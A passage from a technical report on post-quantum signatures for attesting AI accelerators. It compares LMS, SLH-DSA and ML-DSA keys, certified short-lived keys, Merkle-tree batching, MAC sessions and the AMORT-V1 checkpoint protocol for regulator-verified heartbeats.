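For 128s, the headers and requests of 28 chunks add less than 600 bytes, which matters little even on a slow bus. The host's memory is a harder limit, because a management controller that can reassemble only 8,192 bytes could not receive the 128s report, and the accelerator would have to return an error. Almost nothing may interrupt a chunked transfer, so other requests on that connection have to wait until it ends.

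A chain of four certificates with 128s signatures adds about 33 kilobytes. With 192s signatures, the chain slightly exceeds 64 KiB, and a device must refuse to store a chain that large unless it has a further optional capability. The host doesn't need to fetch the chain for every report, since it can ask for a hash and compare it with a stored copy.

Response time is more flexible. SPDM gives a device 100 milliseconds to answer requests that need no cryptography. For the rest, the device declares a value x and has 2ˣ microseconds to answer. A device with SLotH, the hardware accelerator that makes a 128s signature in 0.41 seconds, could declare x = 19, or 0.52 seconds. A device whose processor computes a million hashes a second would need x = 22, or 4.2 seconds.

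A device that misses its limit can reply that it isn't ready and estimate how long it needs, and the host collects the response after that time. Even a small microcontroller that needs most of a minute for a 128s signature could therefore comply with SPDM, provided the host's software waits that long, which a designer should test with the actual host.

Intel engineers described another difficulty with the declared limit in *Post Quantum Design in SPDM for Device Authentication and Key Establishment* (2022). A device declares the limit before the two sides choose an algorithm, so a device that supports both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA has to declare a time long enough for SLH-DSA. When a message gets lost, the host waits that long before retrying, even if the two sides chose ML-DSA. The engineers proposed a second limit for post-quantum algorithms, but SPDM 1.4 still has only one.

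### Measurements from a prototype

The same engineers added post-quantum algorithms to an existing SPDM program and ran it on a programmable network card connected to a host, both with Intel Core processors. They tested SPHINCS+ and two lattice-based schemes, Falcon and Dilithium (which became ML-DSA). Unlike SPDM 1.4, their version could combine a classical signature with a post-quantum one.

Signing took most of the device's time. Dilithium performed much better than Falcon there, and SPHINCS+ took significantly longer than either to sign and to verify. On the host, combining lattice schemes with classical ones less than doubled the time spent on cryptography.

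The ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap. The engineers used "robust" variants of SPHINCS+, which hash more than the variants NIST later standardised, so their results overstate the cost of SLH-DSA. The processor was also far faster than a typical security controller, so every scheme would run slower on one.

D'Onghia and Lioy reach a different conclusion about Falcon, citing a comparison in which it was the most efficient choice. They want attestation to be fast because a slow check gives an attacker more time to exploit a compromised machine. Falcon's signatures are also the smallest of the group, at 666 to 1,280 bytes. But it relies on floating-point arithmetic, which many small processors don't support in hardware, and SPDM 1.4 doesn't list it. On a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) gives about 80 milliseconds for a Falcon-512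 signature and 23 to 72 for ML-DSA-44, depending on the memory available. For an accelerator that has to work with standard hosts, ML-DSA is the more practical fast scheme.

### Where LMS and XMSS have approval

Stateful schemes are approved mainly for signing firmware and software, where the device only verifies signatures. The US National Security Agency's CNSA 2.0 list allows them for this purpose but specifies ML-DSA-87 for other signatures, including attestations. A manufacturer that supplies national security systems can therefore protect an accelerator's firmware with LMS, but should expect to use ML-DSA-87 for the accelerator's attestation reports.

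In RFC 9802, *Use of the HSS and XMSS Hash-Based Signature Algorithms* (2025), Van Geest, Bashiri and colleagues define how X.509 certificates, the format that SPDM requires, carry the keys and signatures of these stateful schemes. They consider the schemes suitable for root authorities, which sign rarely and in secure surroundings, less suitable for authorities lower in the chain, and generally not appropriate for the keys in the final certificates of end devices or users. The format allows such keys, so an LMS attestation key would be possible but would go against that guidance.

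Existing designs follow the same division. Caliptra, an open-source security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed for data-centre chips, can verify LMS signatures on firmware but cannot make them. Its second version uses ML-DSA-87 alongside ECDSA for the device's identity and attestation. OpenTitan can verify SPHINCS+ signatures at start-up, but its attestation certificates use ECDSA. NVIDIA's H100, an AI accelerator released in 2022, also attests over SPDM with an ECDSA key, so an attacker with a quantum computer could forge its reports.

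None of these designs signs routine reports with a hash-based key. A manufacturer can still get much of the security of hash-based attestation by adding a hash-based signature higher in the certificate chain.

### Certifying a short-lived key

SPDM already provides for a device key that certifies a separate attestation key, under the name alias certificates. The chip can create the attestation key while in service. If the device key is hash-based and the attestation key uses ML-DSA, the arrangement works like this:

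1. In the factory, the chip generates its hash-based device key. The manufacturer signs a certificate for it, also with a hash-based scheme.
2. At each start, and once a day after that, the chip generates a new ML-DSA attestation key and keeps the private part only in working memory.
3. The verifier sends a nonce. The chip writes a certificate that contains the new public key, the nonce, the firmware measurements and an expiry time.
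4. The chip signs this certificate with the device key.
5. The verifier checks the chain of signatures, the nonce and the measurements. It stores the new public key and stops accepting the previous one.
6. The chip signs its heartbeats with the ML-DSA key, and the verifier checks them against the stored public key.
7. When the certificate expires, the chip erases the private key and starts again from step 2.

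The nonce proves that the certificate is new, even if the chip has no trustworthy clock. The verifier can measure the expiry time with its own clock, starting when it sends the nonce. An attacker who extracts an attestation key can use it for a day at most.

Chips can also tie the attestation key to the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) derives keys from a secret in the chip and measurements of the code about to run. Changed firmware produces a different key, which needs a new certificate. Such a chip could keep the same key, certified only once, until the firmware changes. Daily keys require more signatures but limit the damage from a stolen key.

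DICE normally uses several layers of firmware, each certifying a key for the next. The Intel engineers point out that every layer must support the post-quantum algorithm. Only the first layer needs the hash-based key, and keeping it there means later, more complex firmware never has access to it.

One certificate a day for five years makes 1,825 signatures. That is too many for a tree with 2¹⁰ leaves, but it uses less than 6% of one with 2¹⁵. Weekly restarts raise the total to 2,085. The 2¹⁵-leaf tree has enough leaves for almost 18 certificates a day over the five years, so the chip can tolerate many unplanned restarts. An owner who restarted it every minute would exhaust the tree in 23 days, so the chip should limit how many certificates it signs each day. An hourly certificate would take 43,800 signatures and require a larger tree.

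Permanent memory is no longer a constraint either, because the chip needs only one write per certificate. A bank of 4,096 fuses would cover the daily certificates and leave 2,271 fuses for restarts.

### LMS or SLH-DSA for the device key

With so few signatures, a stateful scheme loses most of its advantages. The table compares three possible device keys on a processor that computes a million hashes a second.

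| Device key | Signature on the certificate | Time to sign | Record of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, 2¹⁵ leaves, 24-byte hashes, w = 8 | 1,024 bytes | under 0.1 seconds with stored tree nodes | exact counter |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 2.2 seconds | none |
| SLH-DSA 128-24 (NIST draft) | 3,856 bytes | 24 minutes, or 5 with a 4 KB cache | rough count |

Choosing LMS over 128s saves 6,832 bytes a day, or less than 5 bytes per heartbeat, but the manufacturer then has to protect a counter against rollback for the life of the chip. A rollback would do more harm here than in a design that signs heartbeats directly, because someone who forged a certificate could insert their own attestation key and sign any number of false reports with it.

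LMS also fits DICE badly. A DICE chip usually derives its keys again each time it starts, and deriving an LMS key with 2¹⁵ leaves would take the same processor over three and a half minutes. If the chip also reset the counter, it would reuse leaves. An SLH-DSA-128s key takes 0.3 seconds to derive and needs no counter.

SLH-DSA-128s is therefore the better default for the device key. LMS is still an option when the certificate has to be small, for example if a TPM must store it. The 128-24 set would suit a planned daily certificate, since the chip can prepare the next one hours ahead, but it would delay attestation after an unexpected restart.

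Infrequent signing makes the device key easier to protect in other ways. The chip can compute each signature twice to catch faults without a noticeable delay. If the chip limits certificates after restarts, the owner also gets only about two thousand chances in five years, instead of 2.6 million, to measure its power use while the device key is signing.

### Size and signing time per report

The next table compares a certified ML-DSA key with an SLH-DSA key that signs every heartbeat. The ML-DSA sizes include each heartbeat's share of a daily certificate, which consists of the new public key, a 128s signature and about 300 bytes of other data. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* gives the times for a Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz, and the Raspberry Pi 5 times come from the earlier measurements and estimate.

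| Signature on each heartbeat | Bytes per heartbeat | Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz | Raspberry Pi 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 46 seconds | 660 ms (estimated) |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 17,088 | 2.2 seconds | 32 ms |
| ML-DSA-44, certified daily | 2,427 | 23 to 72 ms | not given |
| ML-DSA-65, certified daily | 3,316 | 145 ms | 0.26 ms |

The certificate adds only about 7 bytes to each heartbeat on average, or about 24 bytes if the host fetches the whole chain of four certificates again every day. *Signature Placement in Post-Quantum TLS Certificate Hierarchies* (2026) covers a less favourable case, secure web connections, where the certificates are part of the authentication exchange itself. It warns that two standardised schemes can behave quite differently in such a chain. An attestation verifier that stores the certificate avoids most of that overhead, because each day it checks one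 hash-based signature and 1,440 ML-DSA signatures against the same stored key.

With ML-DSA-65, a heartbeat takes 58% fewer bytes than with 128s, and a plain microcontroller can sign it in 145 milliseconds using a version that needs only 6.5 kilobytes of working memory. The device can therefore send heartbeats on time without a special hash circuit. The microcontroller would still take 46 seconds to sign the daily certificate, so it would have to prepare each new one before the old one expired.

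Reports every second also become realistic. At that rate, a single accelerator would produce 286 megabytes of signatures a day, compared with 679 megabytes with 128s. Gillot and colleagues found that signing with ML-DSA-44 takes about as much energy as signing with ECDSA. The difference was 1.3% on a Raspberry Pi 4 and 19% to 24% on older 32-bit boards.

A two-layer LMS key still gives the smallest reports that use only hash functions, at 1,972 bytes. Using ML-DSA-65 instead adds about 1,300 bytes per heartbeat but avoids maintaining a counter for each one. ML-DSA-87, the set on the CNSA 2.0 list, increases the heartbeat to about 4,634 bytes, which is still 41% smaller than with 128s.

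### What the reports lose by depending on lattices

When a hash-based key certifies an ML-DSA key, a forger can succeed by breaking either scheme. The hash-based signature on the certificate proves that the chip chose that ML-DSA key, but it doesn't protect the reports if someone can compute the matching private key.

Replacing the ML-DSA key every day limits slow attacks. If an attacker needed a month of computation to recover one private key, the verifier would have stopped accepting that key weeks earlier, so the attacker could not use it to forge a live heartbeat. Each key also contains its own random system of equations, so the attacker would have to repeat most of the work for the next key. Daily replacement would not stop an attack that took minutes.

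Old reports need separate protection, because someone who recovers an expired key can write false reports with old dates. If the verifier stored the original reports as they arrived, it can recognise the false ones. But it can't easily convince a court or treaty partner, who might suspect the verifier of forging reports itself. A regulator that expects such disputes should register a hash of each day's reports with an independent party while the ML-DSA key is still secure.

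#### The case for trusting ML-DSA

NIST chose ML-DSA through an open competition that began in 2016, and many cryptographers have tried to break it. Its security rests on the difficulty of two related problems: finding a secret in equations with small errors, and finding short solutions to a system of equations. CIRG judges that the lattice attack Anthropic shared in November 2026 is not a practical threat at ML-DSA's sizes. ML-DSA is also among the newer US standards that Anthropic and OpenAI described as unaffected in their December statement.

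SPDM hosts, TPMs and Caliptra all support ML-DSA or are adding it, so if it failed, the whole industry would have to respond quickly. A designer who uses a less common scheme may avoid that failure but has to maintain more of the software alone. Mistakes in that software could be a greater risk than an unexpected advance in attacks on lattices.

#### The case for signing with hashes only

A hash-based scheme needs fewer assumptions than ML-DSA, which relies on the hardness of lattice problems as well as on a hash function, SHAKE. A serious enough break of SHAKE would damage both ML-DSA and the SHAKE versions of SLH-DSA, while an advance against lattices would damage only ML-DSA. D'Onghia and Lioy also list ML-DSA as vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which matters for a chip in its owner's building, although SLH-DSA needs protection from them too.

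The speed of recent discoveries is another reason for caution. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for US standardisation and had survived two years of expert review. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

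HAWK and ML-DSA rely on different lattice problems. HAWK's public key is a disguised description of a simple lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The private key is the transformation that removes the disguise, and finding such a transformation is called the lattice isomorphism problem. ML-DSA doesn't disguise a known lattice, so an attack on HAWK's keys wouldn't necessarily work against ML-DSA.

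The weakness found in HAWK is therefore weak evidence against ML-DSA's mathematics, but stronger evidence that a few years of expert review can miss a serious flaw and that AI can now find one cheaply. ML-DSA has received much longer and wider scrutiny, which reduces this risk without removing it. The same AI tools can search for weaknesses in hash functions. So far, the December statement gives some reassurance about these too, because the US post-quantum standards include SLH-DSA, whose security depends on SHA-2 or SHAKE.

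ML-DSA with a daily key is a reasonable choice for a heartbeat that matters for only a few minutes. The case for hash-only signatures is stronger when a report must remain convincing for decades, or when the chip cannot receive a new signature scheme after it ships.

### Replacing a broken scheme

A hash-based device key lets the manufacturer recover if ML-DSA fails, without anyone visiting the data centre. The manufacturer writes firmware that uses a different signature scheme and signs it with a hash-based key that the chips already trust. After the update, each chip generates an attestation key for the new scheme and signs that key's certificate with its existing device key. The verifier stops accepting ML-DSA keys and checks the new certificate against the device public key it has had since the chip left the factory.

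If the device key itself used ML-DSA, an attacker who broke ML-DSA could compute the private device key and certify a replacement key as convincingly as the chip could. The verifier could not remotely tell the attacker's key from the chip's, and technicians might have to inspect or replace every accelerator.

Recovery works only if every permanent link is hash-based, including the manufacturer's certificates and the signature on the firmware update. The chip also needs spare memory and a processor that can run a scheme its designers did not plan for. The replacement scheme may not be able to use the ML-DSA circuits.

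If the original firmware allows it, an SLH-DSA device key can sign the heartbeats directly while the manufacturer prepares the update. The signatures are larger and the heartbeats may have to be less frequent, but the key can do this for as long as necessary. An LMS device key with 2¹⁵ leaves could do so for only about three weeks at one heartbeat a minute, and it would need to keep some leaves to certify the replacement. The manufacturer should build this fallback into the first firmware version and test it, because a chip can't use the fallback while waiting for the update that adds it.

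## Signing many reports at once

With a certified ML-DSA key, a chip needs little computation for each signature. A chip can also make fewer signatures, so that even a slow hash-based key can keep up with frequent heartbeats. It can sign a batch of its own reports at once, or open a session with one signature and protect the later reports with MACs. It can also send MAC-protected reports to a collector, which periodically signs a record of everything it has received. Each method delays or weakens the proof that a signature on every report would give.

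### One signature on a tree of reports

To sign a batch, the chip gathers k reports in a Merkle tree and signs only the root:

1. The chip gives each report a sequence number and hashes it with a random value. The result is a leaf of the tree.
2. It immediately sends the report and the random value to the verifier, without a signature.
3. It hashes the leaves together in pairs as they accumulate, and reaches the root after the last report of the batch.
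4. It signs the root together with k and a batch number that only increases.
5. The verifier rebuilds the tree from the reports it received and checks the signature on the root.
6. To show one report to someone else, the verifier passes on the report, its random value, the signature and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root.

The path contains log₂(k) hashes, rounded up. For 60 reports that is six hashes, or 192 bytes, and for a day's 1,440 reports it is eleven, or 352 bytes. While a batch of 60 is open, the chip needs only about 224 bytes of working memory for the tree, because it can discard two hashes once it has combined them.

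The random values keep the other reports in the batch private. Heartbeats are predictable, so without random values, someone who received one report and its path could guess the neighbouring report and check the guess against the neighbour's hash in the path. The chip also adds one prefix before hashing a report and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes, which prevents anyone from passing off an inner node as a report.

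*Batch Signatures, Revisited* (2023) proves that this kind of construction resists forgery and keeps the other messages in the batch private. Batching Falcon-512 signatures on secure web connections allowed 3.2 times as many connections a second, but made signatures about 14% larger and increased the median delay by about 25%. In *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum*, a sensor with 116-byte records sends 2,536 bytes per record if it signs each one with ML-DSA-44, and 140 if it signs one root per 100 records.

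Certificates can share a signature too. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) replaces the signatures on certificates with hash proofs, which cuts the certificate data in a connection from about 13.2 to 3 kilobytes. The manufacturer of 100,000 accelerators could sign one root for all the device certificates. If verifiers already had the signed root, each certificate would need a path of 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, instead of its own 7,856-byte SLH-DSA-128s signature.

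SPDM has a simpler form of batching. The host requests measurements several times without a signature, then requests one signature that covers all the requests and responses. DMTF recommends this to reduce signing overhead. Proving one report to an outsider requires all the messages, about 30 kilobytes for 60 reports of 500 bytes. Almost any other message between host and device restarts the record, so the final signature does not cover the earlier reports. An owner who controls the host could send such a message just before each signature, so a regulator should treat uncovered reports as missing.

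### The accelerator with one signature an hour

If the accelerator still reports every minute but signs once an hour, each batch has 60 reports, and the accelerator needs 43,800 signatures over five years instead of 2,628,000. The table assumes the chip updates its counter for every signature. The LMS keys use 24-byte hashes and w = 8, with tree heights of 15 and 10 for signatures every minute and 10 and 10 for hourly signatures.

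| Five years, one accelerator | Signature every minute | Signature every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 2,628,000 | 43,800 |
| Leaves needed, with the earlier allowances | 2²² | 2¹⁶ |
| Counter writes with LMS | 2,628,000 | 43,800 |
| LMS signatures | 5.2 GB | 81 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128s signatures | 20.6 GB | 344 MB |
| Share of time a 100 MHz Cortex-M4 spends signing with 128s | 125% | 2.1% |

The required tree is six levels shorter, but an LMS signature shrinks only from 1,972 to 1,852 bytes. Nearly all the savings come from making fewer signatures. A processor that computes a million hashes a second can also generate the smaller LMS key in about 14 seconds, compared with nearly four minutes for the larger one.

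The counter becomes much easier to manage. Hourly signatures use less than 9% of a 500,000-write memory limit, so the chip no longer needs to reserve leaves in blocks. It can follow NIST's rule literally by saving the counter before releasing each signature. For a sensor that records data every ten minutes, *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* calculates that signing once a day reduces counter writes from about 52,000 a year to 365.

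A slightly longer interval would allow an even smaller key. A single LMS tree with 2¹⁵ leaves is too small for hourly signatures, but signing every two hours would leave a third of its leaves unused. Each signature takes 1,024 bytes.

SLH-DSA benefits most from the change. A plain microcontroller that is too slow to make a 128s signature every minute can easily make one every hour. NIST's draft 128-24 set also becomes possible, although its slow signing would delay the proof by several more minutes.

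### Reports that wait for their signature

Until the signature arrives, the verifier can't distinguish the accelerator's reports from invented ones. An owner who controls the network could unplug the accelerator and send false heartbeats for the rest of the hour. The verifier would discover this only when the signature failed to arrive or didn't match. With batching alone, it therefore takes about an hour to notice a missing accelerator, instead of about a minute.

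A restart erases the unsigned part of the tree. The verifier still has the reports, but the chip can't sign them because it has lost their leaves. With one unplanned restart a week, an average of 30 reports each time would remain unsigned, or 7,800 in five years, which is 0.3% of the total. The chip can avoid most of this by signing early when it receives a shutdown command. It could also save each leaf in permanent memory, but that would again require one write per report.

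An owner could keep the chip from ever signing by cutting its power every 59 minutes. The verifier should count unsigned reports as missing and require a signature soon after each start.

Also signing each report with a faster scheme avoids the wait. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* suggests ECDSA for records that need quick confirmation, followed by a periodic post-quantum signature on the same records. With the certified ML-DSA keys described earlier, this second layer needs no extra signature. The chip's hash-based device key already signs a certificate every day, and that certificate can include the root of the previous day's reports, which adds 32 bytes. If someone later broke ML-DSA, the reports under those roots could still be verified through the hash-based signatures.

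### Heartbeats inside an authenticated session

A session needs a signature only when it opens. With SPDM and ML-KEM, the lattice-based method for agreeing on keys, it works like this:

1. The verifier sends a random value and a temporary ML-KEM public key.
2. The chip uses that key to create a shared secret and returns it in encrypted form. It signs the exchange, including a hash of its measurements if the verifier asked for one.
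3. Both sides derive session keys from the secret and exchange MACs to confirm that the keys match.
4. Every minute, the chip sends a report with a MAC made with a session key. The verifier checks it immediately.
5. When the session ends, both sides erase the keys. A new session requires another signature.

If each session lasts until the weekly restart, the accelerator makes about 260 signatures in five years. With 128s, these signatures take up 2 megabytes, and 16-byte MACs for all the heartbeats take up another 42 megabytes. If the accelerator opened a new session every hour instead, it would make 43,800 signatures, as many as with hourly batches.

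SPDM can also detect a broken connection. The device sets a keep-alive period of up to 255 seconds, and each side must end the session after two periods without traffic. With a 60-second period, a cut connection ends the session within two minutes. The reports count as traffic, so the accelerator doesn't need SPDM's empty HEARTBEAT messages as long as its reports arrive on time.

A long session could continue after the firmware has changed. DMTF therefore requires the device to end the session when an update changes its measurements, unless the requester has left that decision to the device. A regulator should not leave it to the device, because a new session makes the accelerator sign again with its new firmware.

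The regulator also has to be one end of the session. If the session ends at the host, the host has the keys and its owner can forge any report. The host should only relay messages that it can't read or change.

Even with a hash-based signature, this session depends on lattices, because its keys come from ML-KEM. Someone who could break ML-KEM while the session was open could calculate those keys and send false heartbeats. SPDM also allows a session based on a pre-shared secret key, which avoids lattices and needs no signature, but DMTF warns that such a session does not prove that the holder of the shared key is the device that signed earlier messages. The manufacturer has to establish that link separately, and the verifier has to keep a secret key for every chip.

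### Why a MAC does not convince a third party

The verifier has the same MAC key as the chip, so it can produce a valid tag for any report. This does not matter if the verifier only has to convince itself. A data-centre operator checking whether an accelerator is running approved firmware can rely on the tag, because the operator knows it didn't write the report itself.

A regulator may have to convince a court or a treaty partner that an owner exceeded a limit on computation. If it presents a week of reports with valid MACs, the owner can reply that the regulator wrote them, and the MACs can't settle the dispute. A falsely accused owner has the same problem, since the MACs on genuine reports don't prove that the accelerator made them. Anyone who stole the regulator's keys could also forge reports for every accelerator. With signatures, the regulator stores only public keys, which can't be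 used to forge reports.

### Signed checkpoints in AMORT-V1

Researchers at Ohio University designed *AMORT-V1* for industrial controllers. It combines MACs with periodic signatures so that outsiders can later confirm which device wrote a report. Here, "collector" means the computer that gathers the reports.

1. The collector uses the device's certified ML-KEM key to establish a shared secret, and both sides derive a MAC key from it. The collector also signs the opening record for this period, called an epoch. Without that signature, anyone who knew the device's public key could force it to change keys.
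2. The device sends each report with a sequence number, a timestamp, a measurement hash and a MAC. It can add a second MAC made with a key that only the device knows.
3. The collector checks the first MAC and adds the report to a Merkle tree.
4. After k reports, the collector signs a checkpoint with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. The checkpoint contains the tree's root and the hash of the previous checkpoint. For each device in the batch, it also lists the range of sequence numbers and the root of a smaller tree of that device's reports.
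5. The device then releases its secret keys for those reports, and outsiders can check the second MACs.

In an earlier version of the protocol, the collector could drop one report and add another leaf without changing the total number of leaves or the range of sequence numbers. The smaller trees give each device a separate root, so anyone who has that device's reports can detect the substitution, but someone who has only the checkpoints can't.

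The device-only keys form a hash chain like those in a one-time signature. The device puts the last value in the chain, called the anchor, in the opening record. It then uses the keys in reverse order, so key j hashes to key j − 1. Once the device releases a key, an outsider can hash it back to the anchor and check the MAC, but can't calculate the next key.

### What checkpoints cost on the test hardware

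The testbed had seven Raspberry Pi 5 computers, five of which acted as industrial controllers. The collector's average cost per report is

cost(k) = C_mac + C_leaf + (C_sign + C_fsync) / k

where C_mac is the cost of a MAC, C_leaf the cost of adding a report to the tree, C_sign the cost of a signature and C_fsync the cost of writing the log to permanent storage. The MAC and the leaf together take 2.81 microseconds, whatever the value of k. The other two costs are shared by all the reports in a checkpoint.

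| Checkpoint signature | Permanent log | Cost per report, k = 1 | Cost per report, k = 4,096 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-65 | no | 306 µs | 3.40 µs | 90 times |
| ML-DSA-65 | yes | 4,354 µs | 4.96 µs | 878 times |
| SLH-DSA-128f | yes | 36,200 µs | 12.15 µs | 2,979 times |

Batching saves the most time per report with SLH-DSA, which is the slowest to begin with. At k = 4,096, SLH-DSA still takes more than twice as long per report as ML-DSA, but the difference is only 7 microseconds. With a permanent log, the write takes up 94% of the shared time for ML-DSA, while the signature takes up 88% for SLH-DSA.

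Making checkpoints larger eventually saves little time. Each report's share of the checkpoint time falls to the fixed 2.81 microseconds per report at k = 1,602 for ML-DSA with a log and at k = 12,739 for SLH-DSA. Beyond those sizes, enlarging the checkpoint further can at most halve the total time per report.

These savings don't include the time a device spends measuring its software. Hashing the complete installation took at least 392 milliseconds on this hardware. If a device did that for every report, signing and logging each report separately would take only about 1% of the total time with ML-DSA and 8% with SLH-DSA-128f. Checkpoints therefore save much time only if the device reuses earlier measurements or hashes just the parts that have changed.

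The results are more useful for understanding how the costs scale than for predicting times on an AI accelerator, because its signing processor and memory would differ from a Raspberry Pi's. The division by k applies to any hardware. In the tests, the formula's median error was 1.2% for SLH-DSA and 6.3% for ML-DSA.

### How long a missing report stays hidden

The collector notices a missing heartbeat as soon as it is overdue. An outsider who sees only the checkpoints has to wait for the next one, and this matters if the collector itself is hiding reports. At r reports per unit of time, the longest wait is

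W = k / r.

In trials with k = 64, the next checkpoint revealed an omission after a median of 36 reports and at most 64. With k = 4,096, the median was 2,014 and the maximum 4,079.

The rate r includes reports from all devices that share a checkpoint, so a large fleet fills a checkpoint quickly. The table assumes that each accelerator produces one report a minute.

| Reports per checkpoint | One accelerator | 100,000 accelerators |
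|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 hour | 0.04 seconds |
| 1,602 | 27 hours | 1 second |
| 4,096 | 2.8 days | 2.5 seconds |
| 12,739 | 8.8 days | 7.6 seconds |

A single accelerator must either sign often or accept a long delay, but a fleet can have checkpoints every few seconds with little overhead. For a particular accelerator, the delay would still be closer to a minute, because a gap in its sequence numbers shows up only when the collector commits its next report.

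A checkpoint for 10,000 devices was 550 kilobytes, or about 55 bytes per device. At that size, five years of entries for every report from 100,000 accelerators would take about 14 terabytes, less than 1% of what individual 128s signatures would need.

Restarts can also leave gaps. With k = 64, two interrupted epochs lost 22 and 34 reports that the collector had received but not yet committed. The collector then signs a closing record with the last sequence numbers it received and committed, so outsiders can see how many reports are missing. The device has to protect its own sequence numbers and released keys against rollback, and it does this with the TPM counter described earlier.

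### Proving which device wrote a report

The second MAC requires little computation. A device took 5.54 microseconds to produce it and advance the key chain, and an outsider checking reports in order took 2.95 microseconds per report. But whether the second MAC proves the report's origin depends on who signed the anchor and when the checkpoint became public.

In the published protocol, only the collector signs the record that contains the anchor. The device confirms the key agreement with a MAC, which the collector could also compute. A dishonest collector could therefore invent an epoch, insert its own anchor and write reports that the device never made. The design's 27 attack tests, all of which gave the expected result, do not cover this forgery. An accelerator could prevent it by signing each anchor with its own key. With a new epoch every day, this would take 1,825 signatures in five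 years, few enough for any of the hash-based schemes.

The other weakness is timing, because once the device has released a key, anyone can use it to make a valid MAC for a false report. The collector could then sign a second version of an old checkpoint that includes the false report. Comparing the two versions exposed the conflict in all 200 trials, but an outsider who has only the false version can't make that comparison. Each checkpoint should therefore go to an independent party before the device releases its keys.

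*AMORT-V1* also allows a device to sign a Merkle root of its own reports. The signature proves which device wrote them without relying on the collector or on the timing of released keys. For a regulator, it is more practical to receive heartbeats authenticated with MACs in a session and have the accelerator sign an hourly root over the same reports. The regulator can then detect a missing accelerator within minutes and use the signatures as evidence for third parties.

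### Answers to fresh challenges

A verifier sends a new nonce to check what the chip is running now. If the chip could wait for the hourly signature before answering, an attacker who had installed unapproved firmware would have up to an hour to restore the approved version and then answer correctly.

The chip should therefore close the current batch early, with the answer as its last leaf, and sign the root immediately. This takes one extra signature, which also authenticates all the reports that were waiting. An LMS key with 2²⁰ signatures is enough for about 550 such challenges a day over five years, in addition to the hourly signatures.

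Attestation requests that arrive together can share a signature. *Improving the scalability of platform attestation* describes how a TPM becomes a bottleneck when many requests arrive within a short time. To answer many more requests, the chip can collect new ones while it signs the previous group, then answer them all with the next signature. The SLotH hardware accelerator takes 0.41 seconds per 128s signature, so a request would wait at most about 0.8 seconds. Each answer in a group of 1,000 would need a path of ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

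If the verifier doesn't need to prove the report to anyone else and already has a session open, the chip can return the nonce with a MAC instead. On the Raspberry Pi, computing that MAC took about 2 microseconds.
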